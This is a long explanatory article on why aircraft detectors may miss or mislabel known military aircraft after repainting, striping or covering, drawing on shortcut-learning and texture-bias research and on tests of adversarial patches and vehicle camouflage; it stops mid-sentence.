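# Recognising known military aircraft after their paint or markings change

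## Aircraft detectors and changes of paint or markings

An aircraft detector is a computer-vision model that finds aircraft in an image. It draws a box around each aircraft, labels it with a class such as "Tu-95" (a Russian bomber) and gives a confidence score between 0 and 1. Armed forces use detectors to search satellite and drone images because they receive far more than people can look through.

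Developers train a detector on past images, which show each aircraft in the paint it had at the time. If the owner of a Tu-95 later repaints it, adds stripes or lays tyres on its wings, the correct label is still "Tu-95", but the detector may miss the aircraft or label it as another type.

During the war in Ukraine, Russian crews have put tyres on bombers and zebra stripes on trucks, and outside observers think they did so to confuse machines. There is little public evidence on how well such measures work, and much of it concerns trucks, armoured vehicles or civil aircraft.

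### From image to boxes

The model receives an image as a grid of numbers, usually the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel. Layers of arithmetic turn these numbers into features, starting with edges and patches of colour and building up to larger combinations. Developers train the model to find these features instead of writing them by hand. They supply many images in which people have drawn and labelled the boxes, and a training procedure adjusts the model's weights until its output comes close to those labels.

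YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a widely used one-stage detector, divides the image into a grid and predicts boxes and class probabilities directly from the grid cells. Faster R-CNN works in two stages: it proposes regions that may hold an object, then classifies each region and refines its box. *FlightScope* (El Ghazouali, Venturini and colleagues, 2024) compared eight detectors of these and other designs on satellite and aerial images of airports. It describes two-stage detectors as accurate but slow, and warns that YOLO's grid can make small objects hard to locate exactly. YOLOv5, a version of YOLO, still performed best in its tests.

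Most detectors produce many candidate boxes, many of them duplicates. Where several boxes overlap heavily, software keeps the one with the highest confidence. It also drops any box whose confidence is below a threshold set by the user. If that threshold is 0.5 and new paint lowers the confidence for an aircraft from 0.8 to 0.45, the aircraft is missed even though the model still responds to it.

The model computes a confidence score for each box, but boxes with a score of 0.9 may not be right nine times in ten. Calibration is the agreement between these scores and the actual success rate, and testers have to check it against labelled images.

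### Scoring the boxes

Testers score a detector by running it on images in which people have already marked the aircraft, then checking which predicted boxes match the marked ones. The usual measure of a match is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, a predicted box and a marked box might both be 40 by 40 pixels, with the predicted box 10 pixels too far to the right. They share 30 × 40 = 1,200 pixels and together cover 1,600 + 1,600 − 1,200 = 2,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.6. Many tests accept a match if the IoU is at least 0.5 and the class is correct.

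Now suppose that a set of test images holds four Tu-95s and that the detector reports five, listed here from most to least confident:

| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.70 | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.60 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 0.40 | no | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

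Precision is the share of the detector's reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real aircraft that it finds. Over the whole list, precision is 0.60 and recall is 0.75. Both depend on the threshold. Raising it to 0.65 leaves only the top three reports and lowers recall to 0.50.

Average precision (AP) sums up the whole list in one number. In its simplest form, testers take the precision at each row where another real aircraft appears, count zero for each aircraft the detector misses, and average over all the real aircraft. That gives (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69. If a detector has several classes, mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the AP for each class.

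Under these rules, a misnamed aircraft counts as two errors. If the detector boxes a Tu-95 accurately but labels it "Tu-160", recall falls for the Tu-95 and precision falls for the Tu-160. AP can also hide a failure on new paint. Suppose the bomber missing from the table was the only one of the four in a new paint scheme. The detector then found every aircraft in old paint and none in new paint, but the AP of 0.69 doesn't show this.

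What a published score shows also depends on the dataset's classes. The GDIT aerial airport set, one of the two image collections used in *FlightScope*, labels every plane "airplane". A high AP on this set shows that a model can find aircraft, but not that it can tell a Tu-95 from a Tu-160, whether or not they have been repainted.

### Known types that look different

An aircraft's airframe defines its type, but its paint scheme (the colours and pattern that cover it) may change several times over its service life. *Deception* (Walsh, 2019), a US Air Force thesis on camouflage in air warfare, gives many examples. In the Vietnam years, the F-4 Phantom flew in greens and tan with grey undersides. From the mid-1970s, the Air Force replaced that scheme with "European One", which covered the whole aircraft in two greens and charcoal. Someone who trained a detector only on pictures of the Vietnam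 scheme would still want it to identify the repainted aircraft as an F-4.

Markings are the insignia, numbers, stripes and symbols that crews add over the paint, and they can change much faster than the paint. British aircraft entered the First World War without distinctive markings, and by the autumn of 1914 troops on both sides were shooting at them. Crews added the Union Jack, but Walsh writes that people could not tell it from the German cross at moderate heights. The Royal Flying Corps therefore replaced it on the same aircraft with the French roundel, with the colours reversed.

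Crews can also lay objects such as tyres, nets or covers on an aircraft. Unlike paint, these have thickness. They can hide parts of the airframe, break up its outline and cast shadows, and they may look different in both thermal and ordinary images.

New paint, new markings and added objects change an aircraft's appearance but not its correct type label, which changes only if the airframe is different.

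Labels in use do not always follow that rule. In 1942 the US Army Air Forces had Lockheed paint its photo-reconnaissance P-38s in a special blue "haze" finish, and the converted aircraft were also given new designations, F-4 and later F-5 (unrelated to the Phantom). Labelling by designation would put them in a new class, while labelling by airframe would group them with the other P-38s. Labels can also depend on colour. El Ghazouali and colleagues describe a collection called OPT-Aircraft, which sorts aircraft into seven groups by wings and propellers and then into fourteen sub-groups that take colour and engine position into account. With labels like those, a repaint can change the correct answer, and a model that ignored colour would score lower.

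Naming an aircraft's type regardless of its markings is a different task from reporting that the markings are new. The type label should stay the same when the paint changes, whereas reporting new markings requires detecting that change. A detector that names types perfectly returns "P-51" for both a striped Mustang and a plain one, so its user learns nothing about the stripes.

Sometimes an aircraft's markings matter more than its type. In the Korean War, the American F-86 and the MiG-15 looked so alike at jet speeds that, as Walsh recounts, each side put conspicuous markings on wings and fuselages to tell friend from foe. A user who wants to know about both type and markings needs a type label and a separate signal that the appearance is unfamiliar. The signal cannot replace the label, because an aircraft of a new type also looks unfamiliar.

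### Stripes, tyres and silhouettes

Allied planners designed the best-known change of aircraft markings for human observers. In June 1944 ground crews painted three white and two black bands on the wings and rear fuselages of thousands of aircraft for the Normandy landings. Allied gunners had shot at their own side's aircraft during the invasion of Sicily, and according to Hendrix (2019), a researcher at the RAF Museum, much heavier losses to friendly fire seemed likely over Normandy. For security, the order to paint did not go out until 3 June. Tillman, in an encyclopedia of D-Day, dates the painting to 4 June, but the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Operation Overlord* dates it to the night of 5–6 June.

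Four-engined heavy bombers did not carry these "invasion stripes" because, according to HistoryNet, the Germans flew few such aircraft, so gunners were unlikely to mistake one for an enemy. The stripes were explicitly meant to help people recognise aircraft.

A satellite image of 28 August 2023 shows a Russian Tu-95 bomber at Engels-2 air base, some 300 miles from Ukraine, with tyres on its wings and along the top of its centre fuselage. Tu-160 bombers at the base also had them, and later pictures showed them on other types, including a Su-34 strike aircraft. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) argues that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles whose seeker, the sensor in the nose, compares the view ahead with a stored library of targets. The timing is consistent with this explanation. Ukraine had recently received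 Storm Shadow and SCALP-EG cruise missiles, which have infrared imaging seekers, and had begun to use a land-attack version of its own Neptune missile, which reportedly has one too.

The article's headline presents this purpose as confirmed, based on remarks in September 2024 by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command. Moore said that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". Moore's larger concern was how slowly users can update such models. Moore described an effect on models, without giving figures, but did not establish what Russian commanders intended, and Russia has not said. Some observers thought the tyres were crude physical protection against drones, and they could serve both purposes. A seeker that matches a view against a stored library may also work quite differently from a trained detector,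 so evidence that tyres confuse detectors would not prove that they confuse such seekers.

Someone had painted silhouettes of more Tu-95s on the tarmac beside a tyre-covered Tu-95 at Engels-2. The War Zone thinks they were most likely meant to confuse imaging seekers and draw them away from real aircraft, which is again an inference. A silhouette is not an appearance change, since there is no aircraft under the paint, so a detector should not draw a box around it. If it does, its precision falls, whereas tyres that hide a real bomber reduce its recall.

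The striped trucks of 2026 look more like an attempt to fool a trained detector. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes Ural and KAMAZ trucks with white patterns over dark paint, including on the wheels and tyres. Some patterns are zebra-like stripes and others are swirling and leaf-like. The obvious precedent is the dazzle paint that British warships wore from 1917, which made a ship's course and speed hard for a person at a periscope to judge. Dazzle paint on a truck makes little sense against people, because it makes the truck far more conspicuous. That is a fair reason to think that the painters had machines in mind, particularly as Ukrainian drones increasingly use machine vision to find targets.

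This is still an inference, and nobody has published a measurement of the effect on the drones. Two specialists asked by the broadcaster RFE/RL, Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Military Academy and Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin, both expected the stripes to make a detector perform worse if its training images had none like them. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, told RFE/RL that Ukraine keeps adapting to new Russian camouflage but would not give details. Newdick adds that the paint may not affect infrared sensors, especially at longer wavelengths, and that developers could train a drone to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them.

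The most recent example comes from the US Air Force and is again aimed at human observers. Fletcher (2026), in *US Air Force debuts 'Reaper' camo to mimic enemy forces*, reported on 4 December that a new disruptive scheme for the F-16 is meant to make fighter pilots think more critically in training. The 64th Aggressor Squadron has played the enemy in American exercises since 1972, and Tanenbaum, in *Aggressor’s paint scheme gets a makeover*, described an earlier "Splinter" scheme for its F-16s as a way of representing real threat aircraft more accurately. Any difficulty the Reaper scheme causes detectors would be a side effect. It still tests the labelling rule, because the correct type label is "F-16" even though the paint is meant to make the aircraft pass for something else.

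### How much of the change reaches the image

Paint can affect a detector only if it changes the pixels, and the size of that change depends on how much ground each pixel covers. A stripe 0.5 m wide spans 1.7 pixels at 0.3 m per pixel, about one pixel in images from the Airbus Pleiades satellites (about 0.5 m per pixel), and a sixth of a pixel in PlanetScope images (3 m per pixel), where alternating black and white stripes blur into grey.

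The real invasion stripes of 1944 were narrower still. Tillman gives widths of eight to eighteen inches (about 0.2 to 0.46 m), depending on the size of the aircraft. An image needs at least two pixels for each black-and-white pair to separate alternating bands, so the widest stripes would need pixels of 0.46 m or less and the narrowest would need 0.2 m or less. At 0.3 m per pixel, the wide bands would show as a coarse pattern of light and dark, and the narrow ones would not show reliably. At 3 m, the whole set of five bands, at most 2.3 m across, is narrower than a single pixel, so a model could not count the stripes or identify them as new, however it was trained.

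Lower resolution also makes aircraft types harder to identify, because the airframe covers fewer pixels. A 50 m wingspan, roughly that of a Tu-95, covers 167 pixels at 0.3 m per pixel but only 17 at 3 m. The Planesnet dataset of 20-by-20-pixel PlanetScope tiles has only two labels, "plane" and "no-plane". At that scale, fine markings can hardly mislead a model, but much of the detail that distinguishes one type from another is also lost.

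Paint changes that cover a large area can be visible in coarse imagery even when fine markings are not. Repainting a dark green aircraft pale grey changes nearly every pixel on it, at both 0.3 m and 3 m resolution. White stripes over dark paint lighten the average even where no single stripe is visible. Enough tyres laid side by side on a pale wing could similarly darken the whole surface, although a tyre about a metre across is only a third as wide as a 3 m pixel.

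When the camera is on a drone, the area each pixel covers changes during the flight. At a distance of 500 m, a camera 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view covers a strip about 577 m across, or 0.3 m per pixel. At 50 m, each pixel covers 3 cm, so a half-metre stripe spans about seventeen pixels instead of fewer than two. A pattern that makes no difference to a detector at 500 m may therefore matter a good deal at 50 m.

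## Why new paint can defeat a detector

The airframe defines an aircraft's type, but training reinforces any feature that helps a detector match the labels. If every Tu-95 in the training images is grey and most other objects are not, the detector will probably use grey as evidence for "Tu-95".

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of shortcut learning. A shortcut is a feature that goes along with the right answer in the training data but does not define it. Paint could be one, and so could background, which some classifiers of civil aircraft have learned to use. Testing on held-back images from the same collection won't expose a paint shortcut, because the Tu-95s in those images are grey, just as they are in the training images.

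### A toy score

Suppose a detector adds up the evidence that a box contains a Tu-95. The familiar outline contributes 2.0 and the familiar grey paint 1.5. Because most boxes hold no Tu-95, the detector subtracts a fixed offset of 1.5, leaving a total of 2.0. A sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−total)), converts the total into a confidence between 0 and 1, here 0.88.

After the owner repaints the aircraft, the paint contributes −1.0 instead of 1.5. The total falls to 2.0 − 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the confidence to 0.38. With a threshold of 0.5, the software discards the box, although the outline still contributes as much as before. The software misses the aircraft because it counts unfamiliar paint as evidence against the type. If the paint contributed 0, the total would be 0.5 and the confidence 0.62, and the software would keep the box.

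Simple counts can produce contributions of this size. Suppose 69% of the Tu-95s in the training images are grey, against 15% of everything else. Grey paint then multiplies the odds of a Tu-95 by 0.69 / 0.15 = 4.6, and the natural logarithm of 4.6 is about 1.5. Any other colour multiplies the odds by 0.31 / 0.85 = 0.36, whose logarithm is about −1.0. The penalty grows as the Tu-95s in the training images become more uniform in colour. If 95% of them were grey, another colour would contribute about −2.8, enough to outweigh what the outline adds.

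Familiar paint also means a model learns less about shape from each training example. With a score like this one, each training step changes the weights in proportion to the remaining error, which for a real Tu-95 is 1 minus the confidence. That error is 0.38 with shape alone and 0.12 with shape and grey paint together, so the paint makes each change to the shape weights about two-thirds smaller.

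A real detector mixes shape and paint over many layers, and the effect of one can depend on the other, so nobody can tell from its weights how much each contributes.

### Features that are easy to learn

Whether a model uses a feature depends partly on how reliably the feature indicates the label and partly on how easily the model can extract it. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call these predictivity and availability. In one experiment, they made images containing a circle and a square, each with a colour that indicated the correct class some of the time. When both colours were correct 90% of the time, a ResNet-18 (a common image classifier) relied more on whichever object covered more pixels. When the size difference was large enough, it relied more on the bigger object even if that object's colour was less reliable.

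Their mathematical analysis of a simplified two-layer network shows how a feature's availability trades off against its predictivity. With the usual nonlinear units, the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product *a* × *μ*, where *a* is availability and *μ* is a number that rises with predictivity. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a *μ* of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a *μ* of 1.04. If shape is the 90% feature with an availability of 1, and paint is the 85% feature with an availability of 2, the products are 1.28 for shape and 2.08 for paint, so the network depends more on paint. A purely linear network does not have this bias.

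Hermann and colleagues also trained models to classify birds photographed against land or water. When the background pointed to the wrong class, the models did better after the experimenters removed its colour or reduced its area. Aircraft paint is a likely shortcut because it adds colour and covers the whole airframe, though none of these experiments involved aircraft paint. Training images that always show an aircraft type in the same paint may add to the problem. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), which uses its own measure of availability, found that a shortcut became more available as its correlation with the correct label rose.

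Colour can change the output of object detectors as well as classifiers. *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (2024) gives examples from generated scenes in which a detector's systematic error disappeared when the colour changed from white to grey or from pink to red. These are selected examples, so they show that such errors exist but not how common they are.

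### Four possible results of a repaint

A detector gives each box a score for every aircraft type it knows, and new paint can change several of these scores at once. In an extended version of the toy example, the outline of a Tu-95 adds 0.5 to the score for "Tu-160", since both are large bombers, and the offset stays at 1.5. All the numbers are invented.

| Case | Paint's contribution to "Tu-95" | Paint's contribution to "Tu-160" | Confidence in "Tu-95" | Confidence in "Tu-160" | Output at a threshold of 0.5 |
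|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old paint | 1.5 | −1.0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | Tu-95, 0.88 |
| No box | −1.0 | 0.0 | 0.38 | 0.27 | nothing |
| Wrong type | −1.0 | 1.3 | 0.38 | 0.57 | Tu-160, 0.57 |
| Right type, low confidence | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.57 | 0.27 | Tu-95, 0.57 |
| Wrong type, high confidence | −1.0 | 3.0 | 0.38 | 0.88 | Tu-160, 0.88 |

If the detector draws no box, an analyst has nothing to check. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 would restore this aircraft's box, but it would also let through every other weak box scoring above 0.35, many of them false. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN can also miss the aircraft in its first stage. If that stage proposes no region around the aircraft, the second stage never scores it, so lowering the threshold on the final scores cannot help.

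A detection that scores 0.57 still draws attention to the aircraft even if the label is wrong, and an analyst who looks at the image may correct the label. But 0.57 is only just above the 0.5 threshold, so slightly worse light or a different angle could push the score below it.

The confident wrong label is the most harmful result. Any confidence threshold that removes it also removes the correctly labelled Tu-95s in old paint, which also score 0.88, and an analyst who checks the least certain boxes first will reach it last. Confidence can change with surface appearance. *On Synthetic Texture Datasets* (2024) found that the type of texture could change a model's accuracy by up to 66% and its confidence by up to 40%. In a US Air Force test, a target-recognition model was badly overconfident.

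The effect of new paint depends largely on what it resembles in the training images. If it looks like the usual paint of another aircraft type, it can raise the detector's score for that type. Zebra stripes on a truck resemble nothing in the training set, so their effect is harder to predict. The underlying weakness is that models often depend on very specific features, which RNL's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from Humphreys's laboratory in Texas, calls "brittleness".

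*Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to recognise inputs unlike the training data. It distinguishes covariate shift, where the inputs change but the classes stay the same, from semantic shift, where the classes themselves change. A repainted Tu-95 is an example of covariate shift, and a new bomber type is an example of semantic shift. The paper warns that a model may misclassify or entirely miss objects it never saw in training. The toy scores suggest that the same can happen to a known type in new paint, so the user can't tell from a missing box or a wrong label which kind of shift has occurred.

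### Texture against shape

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) provides the best-known evidence that image models make too little use of shape. The researchers tested four convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which analyse an image by passing small filters across it. All four had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers used style transfer, which redraws one image with the texture of another, to make 1,280 pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The pictures covered 16 categories, including "airplane", and both the networks and human observers classified them.

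Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, and ranged from 17.2% to 42.9% for the other three networks. The networks recognised greyscale versions of ordinary photographs about as well as the colour originals, but another category's texture usually changed their answer.

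Geirhos and colleagues then replaced the texture of every ImageNet picture with the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified by shape 81% of the time. The network's design was unchanged, so its original bias towards texture must have come largely from the training data. A Faster R-CNN object detector also improved when its underlying network was trained on both the original and the stylised pictures, then tuned on the originals. Its mean average precision on a standard test rose from 70.7 to 75.1. Training on the stylised pictures alone brought no gain (70.6).

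### The case against texture bias

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this reading in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They object that the "texture" in the conflict pictures also carried colour and pieces of outline, and that it covered more area than the shape because it filled the background as well as the object. They also argue that the human observers answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

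In their own test, they removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3-by-3 grid broke up the overall outline, and a 6-by-6 grid also broke up the parts. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that kept most edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. The test used 50 pictures in each of 16 categories and had 20 human participants. The models included a vision transformer (ViT), which divides an image into patches and compares them across the whole picture, and CLIP, which is trained to match pictures with text. The table gives the share of original accuracy that remained.

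| Cue disrupted | Humans | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | ViT | CLIP ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall shape | 97% | 83% | 94% | 93% | 96% |
| Local shape | 76% | 28% | 62% | 64% | 76% |
| Texture | 98% | 80% | 87% | 92% | 95% |
| Colour | 100% | 92% | 95% | 98% | 98% |

With basic training, ResNet-50 depended mostly on local shape, such as the form of a wheel or a wing tip, and much less on texture. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods reduce cues but don't fully remove them, and that shuffling creates artificial block edges. Those edges may exaggerate the drop to 28%. They also chose most of the pictures because a ResNet-50 had classified them with high confidence. Such easy pictures may contain enough extra evidence to hide some reliance on texture and colour.

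The 92% for greyscale doesn't predict performance on repainted aircraft, because greyscale removes a cue, whereas a repaint can replace it with a misleading one. In this respect, a repaint is closer to the conflict test. The toy score gives a confidence of 0.62 to an aircraft with no paint evidence, but only 0.38 to one with contrary paint. Bold stripes also add edges that cut across the wings and fuselage, so they may disturb local shape, the cue ResNet-50 depended on most. A detector could therefore fail on new paint even if it has no general bias towards texture.

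Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found further faults in the conflict test in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. Its score is a ratio, so a model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same result as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The score also excludes answers outside a short list of categories. When the researchers counted all of a model's possible answers, CNNs named the shape in 4% of the conflict pictures and the texture in 21%. Much of the supposed preference for texture therefore comes from pictures in which the networks mostly recognised neither the shape nor the texture.

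A replacement test used 6,000 source images in 20 classes, ten recognisable by shape and ten by texture, and presented each cue separately. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, the ordinary ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, against 0.77 on the old test. In the same study, models that made more use of both cues were generally more accurate on ordinary images, so a developer who looks only at overall accuracy has little reason to discourage a model from using paint.

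These criticisms refute the general claim that CNNs prefer texture, but not the narrower claim that surface appearance contributes to their predictions. How much it contributes also depends on the images. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from scratch on five sets of satellite and aerial images and found that removing either texture or colour substantially reduced performance on every set. But many of the classes were kinds of land cover, such as fields and residential areas, which are largely defined by texture. Aircraft types are not, so this result is only weak evidence about them.

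### Vision transformers and foundation models

A newer architecture does not guarantee better use of shape. In the removal test, the ViT performed much like a ResNet-50 with modern training, and CLIP's results were closest to those of people. Kim and colleagues found a clear bias towards shape in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and in DINOv2, which learns from unlabelled images. Both are foundation models, large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks.

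In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter test of whether models recognise overall shape. They generated pairs of pictures in which the same 16 square pieces form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A model got a pair right only if it named both animals correctly, so recognising the pieces was not enough. They tested 86 models on 72 pairs. An ordinary ViT trained on labels got 23.6% of the pairs right. SigLIP, a ViT of the same size trained with text, got 77.8%, although the two were almost equally accurate on ImageNet. ResNet-50 got 16.7%.

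Training on stylised pictures hardly changed this score, although it had greatly raised the shape preference in the earlier work. Doshi and colleagues also found that removing background texture from the conflict pictures raised models' apparent shape preference about as much as stylised training did. This supports the complaint about backgrounds, and it means that a high "shape bias" doesn't prove a model has learned the airframe.

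Foundation models also learn shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 misleading correlations that affect large vision-language models, which take both pictures and text. One group involved texture, material and other physical properties. Fine-tuning a foundation model on aircraft could add more shortcuts. If every Tu-95 in the training images is grey, greyness predicts the label just as it would in training from scratch. A good starting model probably reduces the risk, but these tests used pictures of animals and everyday objects, so they don't measure the reduction for military aircraft.

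### Few pixels and similar outlines

Telling two twin-engined jets apart from above takes much more detail about shape than telling an airplane from an elephant, and the image may not contain that detail. *Aircraft Detection in Satellite Imagery using Deep Learning Object Detectors* (2026) gives the size of an aircraft in low-resolution satellite images as only 10 to 20 pixels. *SPMR* (2026), which proposes a detector for closely related classes, notes that types with subtle differences can look highly similar from overhead, while examples of one type vary in scale, orientation and background.

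A repainted aircraft still has many airframe cues that a detector could in principle use. *Hierarchical Fine-Grained Aerial Object Detection* (2026) assembled images of 30 military and civil aircraft models at 0.3 to 1.1 m per pixel and recorded nine attributes for each model, none of which changes with new paint. Eight describe the airframe: wingspan, length, aspect ratio, wing shape, wing position, number of engines, tail shape and whether it has a canard (a small wing near the nose). The ninth is the manufacturer.

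But some of these cues nearly vanish in coarse images. At 0.8 m per pixel, a fighter 15 m long might cover about 100 pixels, and a canard 1.5 m square about four. Averaging over 100 pixels cuts random noise to a tenth, while averaging over four only halves it. The aircraft's overall colour is therefore a less noisy signal than the canard. It also covers a large area, a property that made the models of Hermann and colleagues more likely to use a feature.

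Size does not always distinguish aircraft types either. Huang and Mayer (2026), in *Not All Confusion Is Equal*, studied a detector for civil airliners in satellite images at about 0.5 to 0.8 m per pixel. They measured how far the lengths and wingspans of two types overlap, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). The Airbus A330 and Boeing 787 scored 0.945, so a detector cannot separate them by size alone, even with more training images. It has to use other features, which could be the shape of the engines or wing tips, or the paint.

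A detector may not make full use of even an obvious difference in size. The A220 is a narrow-body airliner, and the A350 is a much larger wide-body. But when Huang and Mayer made small random changes to their detector's last layer, its preference between these two aircraft varied more than its preference between almost any other pair. They concluded that the detector had not properly learned the boundary between the two types and that more training examples near that boundary should help.

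Reliance on paint probably does more harm in overhead images of similar aircraft types than in ordinary photographs of dissimilar objects. This is an inference, since none of these works tested a detector on the same aircraft before and after repainting. In the toy score, a blurred or shared outline might contribute 0.8 instead of 2.0, so confidence would be 0.69 with familiar paint and 0.15 with new paint. Narrow stripes and numbers are an exception because they blur away at low resolution.

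The variety of paint in the training images also matters. *Fine-Grained Visual Classification of Aircraft* (Maji, Rahtu and colleagues, 2013) presented 10,000 photographs of 100 aircraft variants and noted that different airlines fly the same model in different colours. That variety makes any one livery weaker evidence for a type. The researchers also chose images that differed in photographer, date, airline and airport, which substantially reduced the accuracy of their test classifiers. The classifiers had evidently been benefiting from incidental similarities between images, although the experiment does not separate the effect of livery from those of photographer, date and airport. A military type may have only one or two operators, each with a standard scheme, so its training images may vary much less in paint, and paint may predict its label much better.

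## What tests of painted, patched and covered vehicles have found

Researchers have tested detectors on many vehicles with altered surfaces, but hardly any of these tests used an ordinary repaint. Most used an optimised pattern, also called an adversarial pattern, which a computer adjusts repeatedly to lower a particular detector's confidence.

Air forces usually repaint squadrons for reasons unrelated to detectors. A crew that paints zebra stripes on a truck may well want to confuse a detector, but it chooses the stripes by eye and leaves their effect to chance. An optimiser tries thousands of versions of a pattern and keeps the changes that most impair detection. Its results show how badly a detector can fail when only the surface changes, so they can't be used to estimate the effect of a new squadron scheme or of stripes chosen by eye.

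### Patches on aircraft seen from above

The most relevant test on aircraft comes from TNO, a Dutch research organisation, and its partners. In *Adversarial patch camouflage against aerial detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) digitally added square patches to aircraft in satellite and Google Earth images, then ran YOLOv2, an early version of the YOLO detector, on 850 test images. The largest patch was a fifth of the width and height of the box around the aircraft, or about 10 m across on a Tu-95 with a 50 m wingspan.

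Any patch hides part of the aircraft, so the researchers also tested patches of random coloured noise. The difference between the last two columns is the effect of the pattern itself.

| Patch | Width as a share of the box | AP with noise | AP with optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, on the aircraft | 20% | 52.6% | 5.6% |
| Small, on the aircraft | 10% | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| Two smaller ones, on the aircraft | 7.5% each | 95.4% | 48.9% |
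| Small and less colourful, on the aircraft | 10% | 94.3% | 77.4% |
| Large, beside the aircraft | 20% | 99.0% | 83.3% |

The researchers treated YOLOv2's own detections on the unaltered images as the correct answers, so AP without a patch is 100% by definition. The table measures detections lost once a patch is added and leaves out aircraft that YOLOv2 missed in the unaltered images.

The small optimised patch covered 1% of the box but lowered AP by 56 points more than noise did. The researchers also tried muted colours, since people and defensive software can spot a bright patch more easily, but muting the colours removed most of the effect. The large noise patch nearly halved AP even though it was not optimised.

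The detector had a single class for all aircraft, so these results cover finding aircraft but not identifying their types. Adhikari and colleagues expected a printed patch to have a similar effect on a real aircraft but had not tested this.

### A printed patch in the desert

A team led by the research organisation RAND tested printed patches on a car, and the patches failed to fool the object detectors. For *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used a drone, mostly at a height of 400 feet (122 m), to film a Jeep Wrangler driving around a desert property in California. They used four versions of the detector Faster R-CNN. One was trained only on everyday photographs, and the other three had further training on satellite, aircraft or drone images.

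When patches were added digitally to existing images, the larger optimised patch cut the mAP of the drone-image model from 71% to 2%, while an unoptimised patch of the same size left it at 71%. Average recall with the optimised patch fell only from 77% to 73%. The model still found most of the vehicles but also reported many false ones in and around the patch, so a large drop in AP does not always mean that a model has missed the vehicles.

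In the desert, the team fixed a patch four feet square to the Jeep's roof and laid others on the ground along its route. They could not find a single frame in which a patch worked as intended. To find the cause, they tested close-up phone photographs of the printed patches, which did produce false detections, and a desert frame with a patch added digitally, which also worked. So neither the printing nor the desert background alone can explain the failure.

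Hartnett and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference in scale. In one digital example, resizing either the patch or the image to 89.5% removed the effect completely, and the printed patches differed in scale by far more than that. In satellite images at 0.3 m per pixel, a digital patch 160 pixels wide covers a square 48 m across, about forty times the width of the patch on the Jeep. A camera 400 feet directly overhead, with a 60-degree field of view and an image 1,920 pixels wide, would show the roof patch only about 17 pixels wide. Bright sun, glare and dust also changed the patch's appearance.

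The study also has weaknesses, as the team trained its models with limited resources, judged some of the results by eye and did not search systematically for conditions in which a patch might work. Its patches were meant to create false detections and suppress detection of nearby objects, whereas those of Adhikari and colleagues were meant to hide the aircraft underneath. A ten-metre patch on a bomber might still work, but given this result, a digital test alone is poor evidence that it would.

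### Patterns over the whole vehicle

A pattern that covers the whole vehicle is closer to a repaint than a patch is. In *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025) applied a pattern optimised against YOLOv3 to an Audi E-Tron in the driving simulator CARLA. Average precision fell from 90% to 2%, averaged over views from all around the car and from eight camera elevations.

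They also tested five earlier optimised patterns on the same car. AP with these patterns ranged from 13% to 87%, so some patterns designed to defeat a detector barely work. The researchers then printed their own pattern on a 1:24 scale model, where it worked less well than in the simulator. They did not test a full-size car.

In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, the US Army Research Laboratory and Florida State University, edited real photographs instead. They used a generative model to give each vehicle a new surface while keeping its shape. Some surfaces imitated the ground around the vehicle, and others imitated something common in that kind of scene, such as trees or buildings. One set of images showed cars in New Zealand from above, at 12.5 cm per pixel. The other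 contained everyday photographs of vehicles, including some aircraft and boats.

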